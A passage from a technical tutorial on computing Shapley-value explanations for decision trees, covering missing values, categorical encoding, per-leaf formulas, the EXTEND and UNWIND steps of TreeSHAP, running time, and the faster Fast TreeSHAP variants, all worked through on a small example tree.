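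If the example tree had such defaults, they could differ between its two age tests. For example, if the root sent missing ages left and node 3 sent them right, a non-smoker with an income of 40 and no recorded age would follow the same branches as the 40-year-old and have the same Shapley values of −4.83, 6.17 and 1.67. The −4.83 would be the contribution of knowing that the age is missing.

Libraries also treat a value exactly equal to the threshold differently. Scikit-learn sends it left, while XGBoost sends it right because its test is "less than". In the example tree, this difference determines whether the prediction for a 35-year-old is 90 or 40. The explainer must therefore use the same comparison as the model, or the Shapley values may not add up to the model's prediction. The Python library shapiq, which computes Shapley values for several kinds of tree, stores the comparison with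 each tree it converts. The sample implementation in SHAP's documentation uses "less than" even for scikit-learn forests, so it can take the wrong branch when a value equals the threshold.

Rounding can create ties too. XGBoost and CatBoost round inputs to 32-bit numbers before comparing them with thresholds. The 32-bit version of 0.1 is slightly larger than the 64-bit version. If the threshold is the 32-bit 0.1, XGBoost rounds a 64-bit input of 0.1 up to the threshold and sends it right, whereas a program that compares the unrounded input sends it left. tidymodels' *float precision* warns of this mismatch when a model's rules run in R or in a database, and shapiq prevents it by rounding the inputs first.

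### Categorical features

Some libraries can split directly on a categorical feature, using a set of categories instead of a threshold. A row goes left if its category is in the set and right otherwise. The calculation is the same because the set, like a threshold, determines the branch when the feature is known and determined the covers during training.

Many models instead use one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with one column per category. A column contains 1 for rows in its category and 0 for the others. Each column is a separate player with its own Shapley value. Analysts commonly sum these values to get one for the original feature, as Hwang and colleagues do for race.

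Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally wrong. Let $\phi_Z$ be the value of a categorical feature $Z$ and $\phi_X$ that of the only other feature, and let $\tilde\phi$ denote the values after encoding. The prediction and the average prediction are the same in both versions, so efficiency gives

$$\phi_X+\phi_Z=\tilde\phi_X+\sum_k\tilde\phi_{Z_k}$$

Only the totals have to agree. The additional players create coalitions in which some of the columns are known and others are not, and these can shift credit between $X$ and $Z$. If all the columns of $Z$ form a single player, they are always known or unknown together. Knowing all of them is the same as knowing the category, so every $v(S)$ is the same as before encoding, and both features have their original values.

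The example tree shows the difference if three one-hot columns, "young", "middle" and "old", replace age. The root can test "old" and node 3 can test "middle", with the same rows in every node and the same leaf values. The tree never tests "young", so that column is a null player. For the 40-year-old, the values are:

| Treatment of age | Age | Income | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | −4.83 | 6.17 | 1.67 |
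| Sum of separate columns | 15.83 − 21.56 = −5.72 | 6.67 | 2.06 |

Not being old contributes 15.83, and being middle-aged contributes −21.56. Smoking contributes more than it does when age is a single player. With a single age player, smoking adds nothing once age is known. In some coalitions, we now know that the person isn't old but not that they are middle-aged. Some weight then still reaches node 4, and smoking adds 5 points, or 6.67 if income is also known.

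The shift is small here but can be large enough to change an explanation. Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest on census data with four categorical features and explained 5,000 predictions. Using sums instead of single players changed the ranking of the features in 10% of cases. On average across everyone, education appeared important with sums but unimportant with single players. In a simulated linear model, the sum often had the wrong sign.

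They note that summing was the only option available with TreeSHAP. The path-dependent value function does allow columns to be grouped. If "old" and "middle" belong to the same player, their tests combine exactly as two tests on age do, and the result is again −4.83. Filom and colleagues suggest the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups, which also divides the group's total among its columns.

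## The contribution of a single leaf

The recursion goes through the tree again for every coalition, but the weight that reaches a leaf depends only on the tests along its path. Treating each leaf separately gives a formula for how much it adds to each feature's Shapley value.

### One rule per leaf

A tree is a sum of rules, one for each leaf. A leaf's rule outputs the leaf's value for rows that take the branch towards the leaf at every test on its path, and 0 for all other rows. Every row reaches exactly one leaf, so the rules' outputs add up to the tree's prediction. Yu and colleagues build their algorithm on this decomposition. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, use it to prove the correctness of a related algorithm, which takes the values of unknown features from a reference dataset. Because Shapley values are linear, one can compute them for each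 rule separately and add the results, as with the trees of an ensemble.

In the recursion, the weight that reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each test on the path. If the tested feature is unknown, the factor is the path proportion. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when the instance passes the test and 0 when it fails. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so we can group the factors by feature.

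If no feature is known, all the factors are path proportions, and the weight is the leaf's share of the training rows. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, write this share as the leaf's cover divided by the root's. Multiplying the weight by the leaf's value gives the *empty contribution* $r_\ell$, the amount that leaf $\ell$ adds to $v(\varnothing)$. For leaf B, the empty contribution is 0.2 × 90 = 18.

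When feature $i$ becomes known, a 1 or a 0 takes the place of each of its path proportions. The ratio of the new factors to the old ones is the *leaf multiplier*:

$$q_{i,\ell}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\text{product of the path proportions at the tests on } i} & \text{if the instance passes all tests on } i \text{ on the path to } \ell\\[8pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The path to leaf B tests age twice, with path proportions of 0.6 and 2/3. Their product is 0.4, so knowing the age multiplies the leaf's weight by 1/0.4 = 2.5. The path to leaf C also tests age twice, but the 30-year-old passes only the first test, so the multiplier is 0. If a path never tests a feature, knowing that feature doesn't change the leaf's weight, so the multiplier is 1.

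One feature's multiplier doesn't depend on which other features are known, so the multipliers of all the features in $S$ simply multiply together:

$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell} r_\ell\prod_{i\in S}q_{i,\ell}$$

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, prove this product form by induction on the depth of a node, with repeated tests on one feature included. For the non-smoker aged 30 with an income of 40, the rules and multipliers of the example tree are:

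| Leaf | Rule | Empty contribution | q for age | q for income | q for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 if age ≤ 50 and income ≤ 30 | 3 | 5/3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 90 if age ≤ 35, income > 30, non-smoker | 18 | 2.5 | 4/3 | 1.5 |
| C | 40 if 35 < age ≤ 50 and income > 30 | 6 | 0 | 4/3 | 1 |
| D | 10 if age > 50 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 60 if age ≤ 35, income > 30, smoker | 6 | 2.5 | 4/3 | 0 |

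The empty contributions add up to 37, the average prediction. Multiplying each by its age multiplier gives 5 + 45 + 0 + 0 + 15 = 65, the same $v(\text{age})$ as the recursion gave. Multiplying by the income multiplier as well gives 60 for leaf B, 20 for leaf E and 0 for the others, so $v(\text{age, income})=80$.

Computing the multiplier involves a division, so every path proportion must be greater than zero. The original TreeSHAP algorithm avoids the division by storing two numbers for each feature on the path. Lundberg and colleagues call them $z$, the product of the feature's path proportions, and $o$, which is 1 if the instance passes all the feature's tests and 0 otherwise. The multiplier is $o/z$. For age at leaf B, $z=0.4$ and $o=1$.

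### The Shapley value of one leaf

Each leaf now has its own game, $v_\ell(S)=r_\ell\prod_{j\in S}q_{j,\ell}$. When feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$, the value of this game is multiplied by $q_{i,\ell}$, so it changes by

$$v_\ell(S\cup\{i\})-v_\ell(S)=(q_{i,\ell}-1)\,r_\ell\prod_{j\in S}q_{j,\ell}$$

The first two factors are the same for every $S$. In the subset formula they can therefore move in front of the sum:

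$$\phi_{i,\ell}=(q_{i,\ell}-1)\,r_\ell\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\prod_{j\in S}q_{j,\ell}$$

The sum is a weighted average of products of the other features' multipliers, and each product's weight depends only on how many features it contains. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) calls a game of this kind a *product game*. A tree's game is a weighted sum of product games. The paper applies the same formula to other models with a product structure, including the Cox model, which is common in survival analysis.

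For age at leaf B, the factor in front is (2.5 − 1) × 18 = 27. The other multipliers are 4/3 for income and 1.5 for smoking. The empty coalition gives a product of 1, the two single-feature coalitions give 4/3 and 1.5, and the coalition of both gives 2. With the usual weights for three players,

$$\phi_{\text{age},B}=27\left[\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac43+\tfrac32\right)+\tfrac13\cdot 2\right]=39.75$$

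The same calculation gives 13.5 for income and 18.75 for smoking. Because efficiency holds for each leaf separately, the three values add up to 72, which is the leaf's final contribution of 90 minus its empty contribution of 18.

The formula also determines the sign of each contribution. The sum is positive, because the multipliers are never negative and the empty coalition gives a product of 1. Each multiplier is either 0 or at least 1, since path proportions cannot exceed 1. So a leaf with a positive value adds to the Shapley value of every tested feature on which the instance passes and subtracts from that of every feature on which it fails. A negative leaf value, which is common in boosted trees, reverses these signs.

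### Why features off the path drop out

The path to leaf A tests only age and income, but the sum above runs over all coalitions of the $M$ features. A feature that the path doesn't test has a multiplier of 1, so it is a null player in the leaf's game, even if other parts of the tree test it. We can leave such features out of the sum.

Laberge and Pequignot prove this in three lines. Let $k$ be a feature that the path doesn't test, and let $S$ be a coalition of $s$ features that contains neither $i$ nor $k$. Adding $k$ to $S$ multiplies the product by 1, so the terms for $S$ and $S\cup\{k\}$ differ only in their weights. These add up to

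$$\frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!}+\frac{(s+1)!\,(M-s-2)!}{M!}=\frac{s!\,(M-s-2)!\,\bigl[(M-s-1)+(s+1)\bigr]}{M!}=\frac{s!\,(M-s-2)!}{(M-1)!}$$

The square bracket equals $M$, which cancels against the factorial below. The result is exactly the weight of a coalition of $s$ features in a game with $M-1$ players, so removing $k$ from the game leaves $\phi_{i,\ell}$ unchanged. Repeating the step for every other feature off the path leaves only the set $F_\ell$ of features that the path does test. If it contains $d_\ell$ features, then

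$$\phi_{i,\ell}=(q_{i,\ell}-1)\,r_\ell\sum_{S\subseteq F_\ell\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d_\ell-|S|-1)!}{d_\ell!}\prod_{j\in S}q_{j,\ell}$$

If $i$ itself is off the path, the factor $q_{i,\ell}-1$ is zero and so is the leaf's contribution.

Smoking drops out at leaf A. When we calculate the contribution to age with all three features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3 and the coalition of smoking alone has a weight of 1/6. Both have a product of 1, so together they add up to 1/2, the weight of the empty coalition in a two-player game. The coalitions that contain income have a product of 0. The leaf therefore contributes (5/3 − 1) × 3 × 1/2 = 1 to age.

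This result needs a stronger property than the null-player property in the first section, which requires only that a null player receive zero. The stronger property, called *Null Player Out*, requires that removing a null player leave everyone else's value unchanged. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, note that the Shapley value satisfies it. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, also satisfies it. But a rule that uses the Shapley value when the number of players is odd and the Banzhaf value when it is even gives null players zero without satisfying Null Player Out. At leaf B, that rule would assign age 39.75 with three features in the dataset, and 39.375 with a fourth feature that the tree never tests. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic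 Values* (2025) points out that earlier methods for computing Shapley and Banzhaf values of trees rely on being able to drop players that contribute nothing.

When the sum covers only the features on the path, the weights must also be based on the number of those features. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) includes a formula that sums over the features on the path but keeps the weights for all the features in the dataset. The two versions agree when the path tests every feature, as the paths to leaves B and E do. At leaf A, the printed weights would give 0.67 for age and −1.83 for income, instead of 1 and −4, and the total would no longer be −3. The formula used in the rest of the paper bases its weights on the number of features on the path, so the paper's results aren't affected.

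The number of terms can be small even for deep trees, because repeated tests on one feature count only once. In one of the XGBoost models that Wettenstein and colleagues trained on California housing data, the longest path has 20 tests, but no path has more than 8 distinct features. The sum for one feature at one leaf therefore has at most $2^7=128$ terms. The number of terms still doubles with each additional distinct feature on the path, so listing subsets remains slow when paths test many features.

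The Banzhaf value can be computed without listing subsets. Karczmarz and colleagues show that each of the other features on the path contributes a factor of $(1+q)/2$, the average of its factors when unknown and known. For age at leaf B, this gives 27 × 7/6 × 5/4 = 39.375. However, Banzhaf values lack the efficiency property, and those for the whole example tree add up to 52.625 instead of 53. The Shapley weights vary with the size of the coalition, so the Shapley sum doesn't split into separate factors. It requires only one total for each size, though, and Yu and colleagues store these totals as the coefficients of a polynomial.

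### Adding up the five leaves

Applying the formula to every leaf of the example tree gives the following contributions:

| Leaf | Age | Income | Smoking | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −4 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 39.75 | 13.5 | 18.75 | 72 |
| C | −7 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| D | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| E | 5 | 1.5 | −12.5 | −6 |
| **Total** | **34.75** | **12** | **6.25** | **53** |

The column totals match the Shapley values computed earlier from the eight coalitions. Leaf D has only one player, so age gets the whole change of −4. Leaves B and E have the same multipliers for age and income, but smoking raises the weight of leaf B and removes leaf E, which also affects the age and income columns. At leaf E, every coalition that includes smoking has a product of 0, so age and income contribute only in orders where they come before smoking.

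### Leaves the instance does not reach

A multiplier of zero means that knowing the feature rules out the leaf. The multiplier is zero whether the instance fails one of the feature's tests or several. Once the feature is known, the path proportions at those tests don't matter either, although they still determine the leaf's empty contribution.

When the instance fails on several features, the first of them to arrive reduces the leaf's contribution to zero, and the others change nothing. For example, a 60-year-old smoker with an income of 25 fails on all three features at leaf B. The leaf's empty contribution is again 18. Each feature arrives first in a third of the orders and removes the full 18 in those orders, so each receives −6. In the formula, only the empty coalition has a non-zero product, and its weight is 1/3.

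Every leaf that the instance doesn't reach has at least one multiplier of zero, so it contributes nothing to the prediction. But it does contribute to the average prediction, $v(\varnothing)$, and the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus this average. Leaves A, C, D and E together supply 19 of the 37 points in the average. They supply none once every feature is known, so their row totals are negative and sum to −19.

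Leaf B alone would give 39.75 for age, 13.5 for income and 18.75 for smoking, which makes smoking look more important than income. Those are the Shapley values of a different model, one that predicts 90 for young non-smokers with incomes above 30 and 0 for everyone else. The actual tree predicts 60 for young smokers with incomes above 30. Leaf E's contribution accounts for this by subtracting 12.5 from smoking's 18.75.

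A Shapley value can come entirely from unreached leaves. For example, when the non-smoker is 40 instead of 30, smoking has a Shapley value of 1.67, which is the sum of 5 from leaf B and −3.33 from leaf E.

The individual rows are harder to interpret than the column totals. Leaf D contributes −4 to age, even though it has the lowest value in the tree and ruling it out should favor a high prediction. This is because its row shows only the loss of the leaf's own 4 points. The weight it loses goes to other leaves, and the gain appears in their rows.

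Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, write each Shapley value as a sum of leaf values multiplied by coefficients, which makes the compensation easier to see. A coefficient is the Shapley-weighted average change in the leaf's weight when the feature becomes known, and it doesn't depend on the leaf values. For age at leaf D, it is −0.4. The weights of all the leaves always add up to 1, so a feature's coefficients must add up to zero. Smoking has a coefficient of 5/24 at leaf B and −5/24 at leaf E, and zero elsewhere. Its Shapley value is therefore 5/24 of the difference between the two leaf values:

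$$\phi_{\text{smoking}}=\tfrac{5}{24}(90-60)=6.25$$

Adding the same number to every leaf value therefore changes the rows of the table but not the column totals. If we subtract the average, 37, from every leaf, leaf D has a value of −27 and its contribution to age is 10.8, which has the expected sign. Leaf B's contribution to age drops from 39.75 to 23.41, and the total for age is still 34.75.

The coefficients also show how an error in one leaf value affects the explanation. The value of leaf E comes from only ten training rows. If it were 66 instead of 60, the prediction for the 30-year-old non-smoker would still be 90, but smoking's Shapley value would fall from 6.25 to 5. Age's would rise by 0.5 and income's by 0.15.

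Zhu and colleagues use this dependence to calculate ranges for Shapley values. They add a small number of rows with unknown outcomes to the leaves and work out how far each leaf value could move. For example, if 10 of the 30 rows at a leaf belong to the class of interest, one more row would put the leaf's value between 10/31 and 11/31. The coefficients then convert these ranges into a range for each Shapley value. The method keeps the path proportions fixed, but more training rows would also change the covers. The ranges therefore reflect only part of the uncertainty from a small training set.

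## Counting subsets by size while descending the tree

The formula for a leaf still contains a sum over all subsets of the features on its path. TreeSHAP replaces the subsets with one number for each coalition size, so a path that tests 10 features needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The algorithm goes through the tree once, takes both branches at every test, and updates the numbers on the way down. Lundberg and colleagues describe this as similar to running the EXPVALUE recursion for all $2^M$ coalitions at the same time.

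### Why a single total is not enough

The Shapley formula weights coalitions differently according to their size. The simplest way to handle all coalitions at once, which is to keep one total per branch of the weight they send down it, therefore can't give the Shapley value at a leaf.

Computing age's contribution at leaf B of the example tree, for instance, involves four coalitions of the other two features on the path, income and smoking. Income has a factor of 0.75 when it is unknown, and smoking has a factor of 2/3. Each factor is 1 when the feature is known, because the 30-year-old non-smoker with an income of 40 passes both tests.

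| Known, apart from age | Product for income and smoking | Weight in the Shapley formula |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| income | 0.6667 | 1/6 |
| smoking | 0.75 | 1/6 |
| both | 1 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 0.7361. Knowing the age raises age's factor from 0.4 to 1, and the leaf's value is 90, so age's contribution is 0.7361 × 0.6 × 90 = 39.75, as before. With a single total, we would know only the sum of the four products, 2.9167. From that we could calculate their plain average, 0.7292, which gives the leaf's Banzhaf value, 39.375.

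Coalitions of the same size have the same weight, so we can add their marginal contributions together before weighting them. The totals for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.5, 1.4167 and 1, which are enough to calculate the Shapley value of 0.7361.

### The numbers TreeSHAP keeps

For each distinct feature on the path so far, TreeSHAP stores two numbers from the leaf formula. The *zero fraction* $z$ is the factor that applies when the feature is unknown, and the *one fraction* $o$ is the factor, either 1 or 0, that applies when it is known.

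TreeSHAP also stores a weight $w_k$ for each coalition size $k$. After $d$ distinct features, there are $d+1$ weights:

$$w_k=\frac{k!\,(d-k)!}{(d+1)!}\sum_{|S|=k}\;\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\notin S}z_j,\qquad k=0,\dots,d$$

The sum runs over all subsets of $k$ features on the path. The fraction in front is the Shapley weight of a coalition of $k$ players in a game with $d+1$ players, one more than the number of features on the path. When we remove a feature at the leaf, $d-1$ features remain and the fraction becomes $k!\,(d-1-k)!/d!$. This is the Shapley weight for adding the removed feature to a coalition of $k$ others, so the extra player is the removed feature.

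### EXTEND

The procedure EXTEND adds a feature to the path. Before any feature is on the path, the only weight is $w_0=1$. Suppose that the new feature is the $d$-th and has fractions $z$ and $o$. If $w_0,\dots,w_{d-1}$ are the old weights, the new ones are

$$w'_k=z\,w_k\,\frac{d-k}{d+1}+o\,w_{k-1}\,\frac{k}{d+1},\qquad k=0,\dots,d$$

where $w_{-1}$ and $w_d$ count as zero. A coalition of size $k$ on the longer path either leaves out the new feature or includes it. If it leaves the feature out, the coalition already had $k$ members and its product gains a factor of $z$. If it includes the feature, it previously had $k-1$ members and its product gains a factor of $o$.

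The other two factors adjust the Shapley weights for the additional player. Let $e_k$ be the sum of products over subsets of size $k$ before the extension, so that $w_k=e_k\,k!\,(d-1-k)!/d!$. After the extension, the sum is $z\,e_k+o\,e_{k-1}$ and its Shapley weight is $k!\,(d-k)!/(d+1)!$. Dividing this weight by the old weight for $e_k$ gives $(d-k)/(d+1)$, and dividing it by the old weight for $e_{k-1}$ gives $k/(d+1)$. These ratios are the two factors, so the definition still holds after each extension.

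Code that updates the weights in place has to work from the largest size down to the smallest, because each new $w'_k$ depends on the old $w_{k-1}$, which an upward loop would already have changed.

### UNWIND

UNWIND removes a feature by solving the same equations in the opposite direction. Let $w_0,\dots,w_d$ be the current weights and $u_0,\dots,u_{d-1}$ the weights without the feature. If the feature's one fraction is 1, the largest coalition size gives a place to start, because only one term contributes to $w_d$:

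$$u_{d-1}=\frac{d+1}{d\,o}\,w_d$$

The remaining weights follow in descending order. For $k=d-2,\dots,0$,

$$u_k=\frac{d+1}{(k+1)\,o}\left[w_{k+1}-z\,u_{k+1}\,\frac{d-k-1}{d+1}\right]$$

The bracket takes away the part of $w_{k+1}$ that came from coalitions without the feature. The rest came from coalitions that include it.

If the one fraction is 0, these formulas divide by zero. But then EXTEND added nothing to the weights except the terms with $z$, and we can undo each of them separately:

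$$u_k=\frac{d+1}{(d-k)\,z}\,w_k,\qquad k=0,\dots,d-1$$

Only this step in TreeSHAP divides by a path proportion, so it breaks if the instance fails a test whose other branch has zero cover.

The definition of $w_k$ doesn't depend on the order in which features joined the path, so UNWIND can remove any feature, not only the last one added.

### Indices in the printed versions

The recurrences above match SHAP's sample Python implementation. Published pseudocode is less reliable, partly because the path includes a dummy entry for the root. A path with $d$ features therefore has length $d+1$, and the two numbers are easy to confuse.

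The first pseudocode for EXTEND, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), loops over the right range but writes the new entry one place too far along and never sets the starting weight to 1. The 2018 version by Lundberg and colleagues fixes both mistakes but leaves the loop unchanged. Because the length variable is now smaller by one, the loop, which counts down, skips its first step and uses the wrong denominator in the others. If run as printed, it would always leave the weight of the largest coalition at zero. Mitchell and colleagues print EXTEND and UNWIND correctly when describing the original algorithm, but their parallel version of UNWIND has a misplaced bracket.

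A simple test catches most of these errors. If every zero and one fraction is 1, all $d+1$ weights must equal $1/(d+1)$, because there are $d!/(k!\,(d-k)!)$ subsets of size $k$ and each contributes the same amount.

### The path to leaf B

The table follows the weights down to leaf B. The instance passes every test on the way, so every one fraction is 1.

| Step | Zero fraction | $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
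|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the root | – | 1 | | | |
| Add age | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | | |
| Add income | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.3333 | |
| Remove age | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.5 | | |
| Add age again | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1917 | 0.3333 | |
| Add smoking | 2/3 | 0.05 | 0.0889 | 0.1514 | 0.25 |

At node 3, the tree tests age for the second time. The path already has an entry for age from the root, with a zero fraction of 0.6. TreeSHAP removes this entry with UNWIND, which leaves weights of 0.375 and 0.5, as if income had been the only feature so far. It then multiplies 0.6 by the new path proportion of 2/3 and adds age again with a zero fraction of 0.4.

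Changing the stored fraction from 0.6 to 0.4 without this procedure wouldn't work, because the weights were already computed with 0.6. Adding a second entry for age would also be wrong, because it would turn the two age tests into separate players, and some coalitions would include one test but not the other. One-hot columns cause the same problem when they are treated as separate players.

At the leaf, TreeSHAP uses UNWIND for a different purpose. It removes each feature in turn, always starting from the full set of weights, and adds up what remains. For age, the calculation is

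$$\begin{aligned}u_2&=\tfrac43\cdot 0.25=0.3333\\u_1&=\tfrac42\left(0.1514-0.4\cdot 0.3333\cdot\tfrac14\right)=0.2361\\u_0&=4\left(0.0889-0.4\cdot 0.2361\cdot\tfrac24\right)=0.1667\end{aligned}$$

The total is 0.7361, the same as the weighted sum over the four coalitions. Multiplying it by the difference between the removed feature's two fractions and by the leaf's value gives the contribution:

$$\phi_{i,\ell}=(o_i-z_i)\cdot\text{value of }\ell\cdot\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}u_k$$

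| Removed feature | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Total | $(o-z)\times 90$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.1667 | 0.2361 | 0.3333 | 0.7361 | 54 | 39.75 |
| Income | 0.0889 | 0.1778 | 0.3333 | 0.6 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Smoking | 0.1 | 0.1917 | 0.3333 | 0.625 | 30 | 18.75 |

The three contributions match the row for leaf B in the table of leaf contributions. Smoking was the last feature added, so removing it restores the weights from the previous line.

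Leaf E needs the separate formula for a one fraction of zero. Its path matches leaf B's down to node 4, then takes the smokers' branch, which has a zero fraction of 1/3 and a one fraction of 0. EXTEND gives the weights 0.025, 0.0319, 0.0278 and 0. Removing smoking gives $u_0=4\cdot 0.025/(3\cdot\tfrac13)=0.1$, and the same formula gives $u_1=0.1917$ and $u_2=0.3333$. The total is again 0.625, because the other features on the two paths are the same. Smoking's contribution at leaf E is 0.625 × (0 − 1/3) × 60 = −12.5.

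### The complete algorithm

With EXTEND and UNWIND defined on the list of weights, the rest of TreeSHAP is short:

```
function VISIT(node, path, w):
    if node is a leaf:
        for each entry (i, z, o) in path:
            phi[i] += sum(UNWIND(w, z, o)) * (o - z) * value[node]
        return
    i = feature[node]
    z, o = 1, 1
    if path has an entry for i:
        z, o = fractions in that entry
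        w = UNWIND(w, z, o)
        path = path without that entry
    for child in (left[node], right[node]):
        z_new = z * cover[child] / cover[node]
        o_new = o if the instance goes to child, else 0
        VISIT(child, path + [(i, z_new, o_new)], EXTEND(w, z_new, o_new))

VISIT(root, [], [1])
```

The function visits both children of every node, whichever way the instance goes. The one fraction keeps its earlier value for the child the instance goes to and becomes 0 for the other child. If the instance already left this path at an earlier split on the same feature, the one fraction is 0 for both children and stays 0 further down.

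On the path to leaf C, age passes one test and fails the next. TreeSHAP removes age at node 3 and adds it again with a zero fraction of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and a one fraction of 0. The weights become 0.05, 0.0333 and 0. Removing age restores the weights 0.375 and 0.5, so age's contribution is 0.875 × (−0.2) × 40 = −7. Removing income leaves weights of 0.1 and 0, so income's contribution is 0.1 × 0.25 × 40 = 1.

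The function never uses $v(\varnothing)$. SHAP's sample implementation computes each tree's average prediction separately, by averaging the leaf values up the tree, weighted by cover. It returns the ensemble's average prediction after the Shapley values.

### Running time and memory

A path of depth $D$ has at most $D$ distinct features, so EXTEND and UNWIND each take $O(D)$ steps. A binary tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ tests, so descending the tree takes $O(LD)$ steps, including searching for earlier entries and removing repeated features. At each leaf, TreeSHAP calls UNWIND up to $D$ times, which takes $O(D^2)$ steps, or $O(LD^2)$ over all leaves. The running time for $T$ trees is $O(TLD^2)$.

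UNWIND keeps the running time per leaf at $O(D^2)$. Without it, we would have to rebuild the weights for each feature from all the other features, which would take $O(D^2)$ time per feature and $O(D^3)$ per leaf.

If paths test the same features repeatedly, the bound is loose. The weights and the loop at the leaf depend on the number of distinct features, so $O(TLd^2)$ also holds, where $d$ is the largest number of distinct features on any path. In the California housing model, whose paths have up to 20 tests but at most 8 distinct features, this reduces the squared factor from 400 to 64.

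The algorithm uses $O(D^2+M)$ memory. It uses the parent's weights for both children, so it keeps a separate copy of the path for each level of the recursion. The copies have lengths 1 to $D+1$, for a total of $(D+1)(D+2)/2$ entries. SHAP's sample implementation reserves one triangular block of about this size in advance and reuses it for every tree. The $M$ term is for the Shapley values.

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a prediction in 0.08 seconds for an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10. For a model of that size, $TLD^2$ is at most about $10^8$, while $TL2^M$ is about $10^{36}$. The sample Python implementation is much slower than the libraries' compiled code. On SHAP's documentation page, it takes 10.2 seconds to explain 1,000 rows with a forest of 1,000 trees of depth 4.

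### Interaction values from repeated runs

The same procedures give *SHAP interaction values*, which show how much of a feature's Shapley value depends on its combination with each other feature. Lundberg and colleagues calculate them by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature $j$, once with $j$ fixed as known and once as unknown. The interaction value of $i$ and $j$ is half the difference between the two Shapley values of $i$, and the other half goes to $j$.

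In the example tree, suppose age is fixed as known. Smoking adds 7.5 points if it joins before income and 10 if it joins after, so its Shapley value in this two-player game is 8.75. If age is fixed as unknown, smoking adds 3 or 4 points, and its value is 3.5. The interaction value of smoking and age is therefore (8.75 − 3.5)/2 = 2.625. The same calculation gives 0.875 for smoking and income. Subtracting both interaction values from smoking's Shapley value of 6.25 leaves 2.75, which Lundberg and colleagues call the main effect.

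The algorithm doesn't call EXTEND at a test on the fixed feature. If the feature is known, the algorithm follows only the branch that the instance takes. If the feature is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and multiplies the results by the path proportions. Repeating this for all $M$ features takes $O(TLD^2M)$ time, which is slow with hundreds of features.

### Fast TreeSHAP

Even without interactions, TreeSHAP can be too slow for large datasets. For a random forest with 400 trees of depth 12, explaining 20 million rows can take 15 hours on a server with 100 cores (Yang, 2021). Yang's *Fast TreeSHAP* introduces two faster versions that produce the same values.

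A coalition contributes nothing to a leaf if it contains a feature on which the instance fails, so Version 1 keeps weights only for coalitions of features that the instance passes. It multiplies the zero fractions of the failed features into a separate product. At the leaf, each passed feature needs its own call to UNWIND, but one calculation is enough for all the failed features. They are interchangeable, since knowing any of them removes the leaf, and so they all receive the same amount.

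In a complete tree whose paths never repeat a feature, each leaf corresponds to a different pattern of passes and failures, so the instance fails on average on half of the features along a leaf's path. Version 1 then processes about half as many weights and makes about half as many calls, which reduces this part of the work to about a quarter. The asymptotic running time remains $O(TLD^2)$. In Yang's tests, the speedup was about 1.5 times, probably because the program also does other work that the change doesn't reduce.

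Version 2 removes the calls to UNWIND at the leaves. The total that UNWIND produces depends only on the path proportions and on which features the instance passes. At leaf B, the total for age is 0.7361 for anyone who passes the income and smoking tests. A 60-year-old non-smoker with an income of 40 fails the age test, but the total is the same, so age's contribution is 0.7361 × (0 − 0.4) × 90 = −26.5. Yang's program therefore calculates the totals once for every possible set of passed features and stores them in a table.

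A path with $d$ distinct features has $2^d$ such sets. The table has one row per leaf and up to $2^D$ columns, and building it takes $O(L2^DD)$ time for each tree. Afterwards, the program needs only one lookup for each feature at each leaf. The time for explaining $n$ rows with $T$ trees is therefore

$$O(TL2^DD+nTLD)$$

This brings back an exponential term, but with the depth in the exponent instead of the number of features, and the program does this work only once per model. According to Yang, the table saves work if the number of rows is greater than about $2^{D+1}/D$, which is 22 rows for a depth of 6 and 2,341 for a depth of 14.

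Memory sets a stricter limit. In a complete tree, $L=2^D$, so the table has $2^{2D}$ entries. At 8 bytes per entry, it takes 32 KB at depth 6, 8 MB at depth 10 and 2 GB at depth 14. Real trees of that depth usually have far fewer leaves. The timings below are for explaining 10,000 rows on one processor core, using random forests of 100 trees trained on the Adult dataset. The last column gives the table's size for a single tree.

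| Maximum depth | TreeSHAP | Version 1 | Version 2 | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 s | 2.1 s | 1.3 s | 2 KB |
| 8 | 61 s | 44 s | 27 s | 368 KB |
| 12 | 480 s | 334 s | 161 s | 24.9 MB |
| 16 | 1,806 s | 1,225 s | 828 s | 955 MB |

At a depth of 16, version 2 spent 269 of its 828 seconds building the tables. A company that trains a model once a month and explains new rows every day can save the tables to disk and reuse them, leaving 559 seconds, less than a third of TreeSHAP's time. On all the test models, the new values differed from the original ones by at most about $10^{-13}$.

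### GPUTreeShap

Mitchell and colleagues adapted the counting scheme to graphics processors (GPUs). On an ordinary processor, TreeSHAP runs in parallel by giving each core different rows to explain. This works badly on a GPU, where threads run in groups of 32, called *warps*, and all the active threads in a warp must execute the same instruction. If each thread followed its own recursion, they would soon be at different steps, and many would have to wait.

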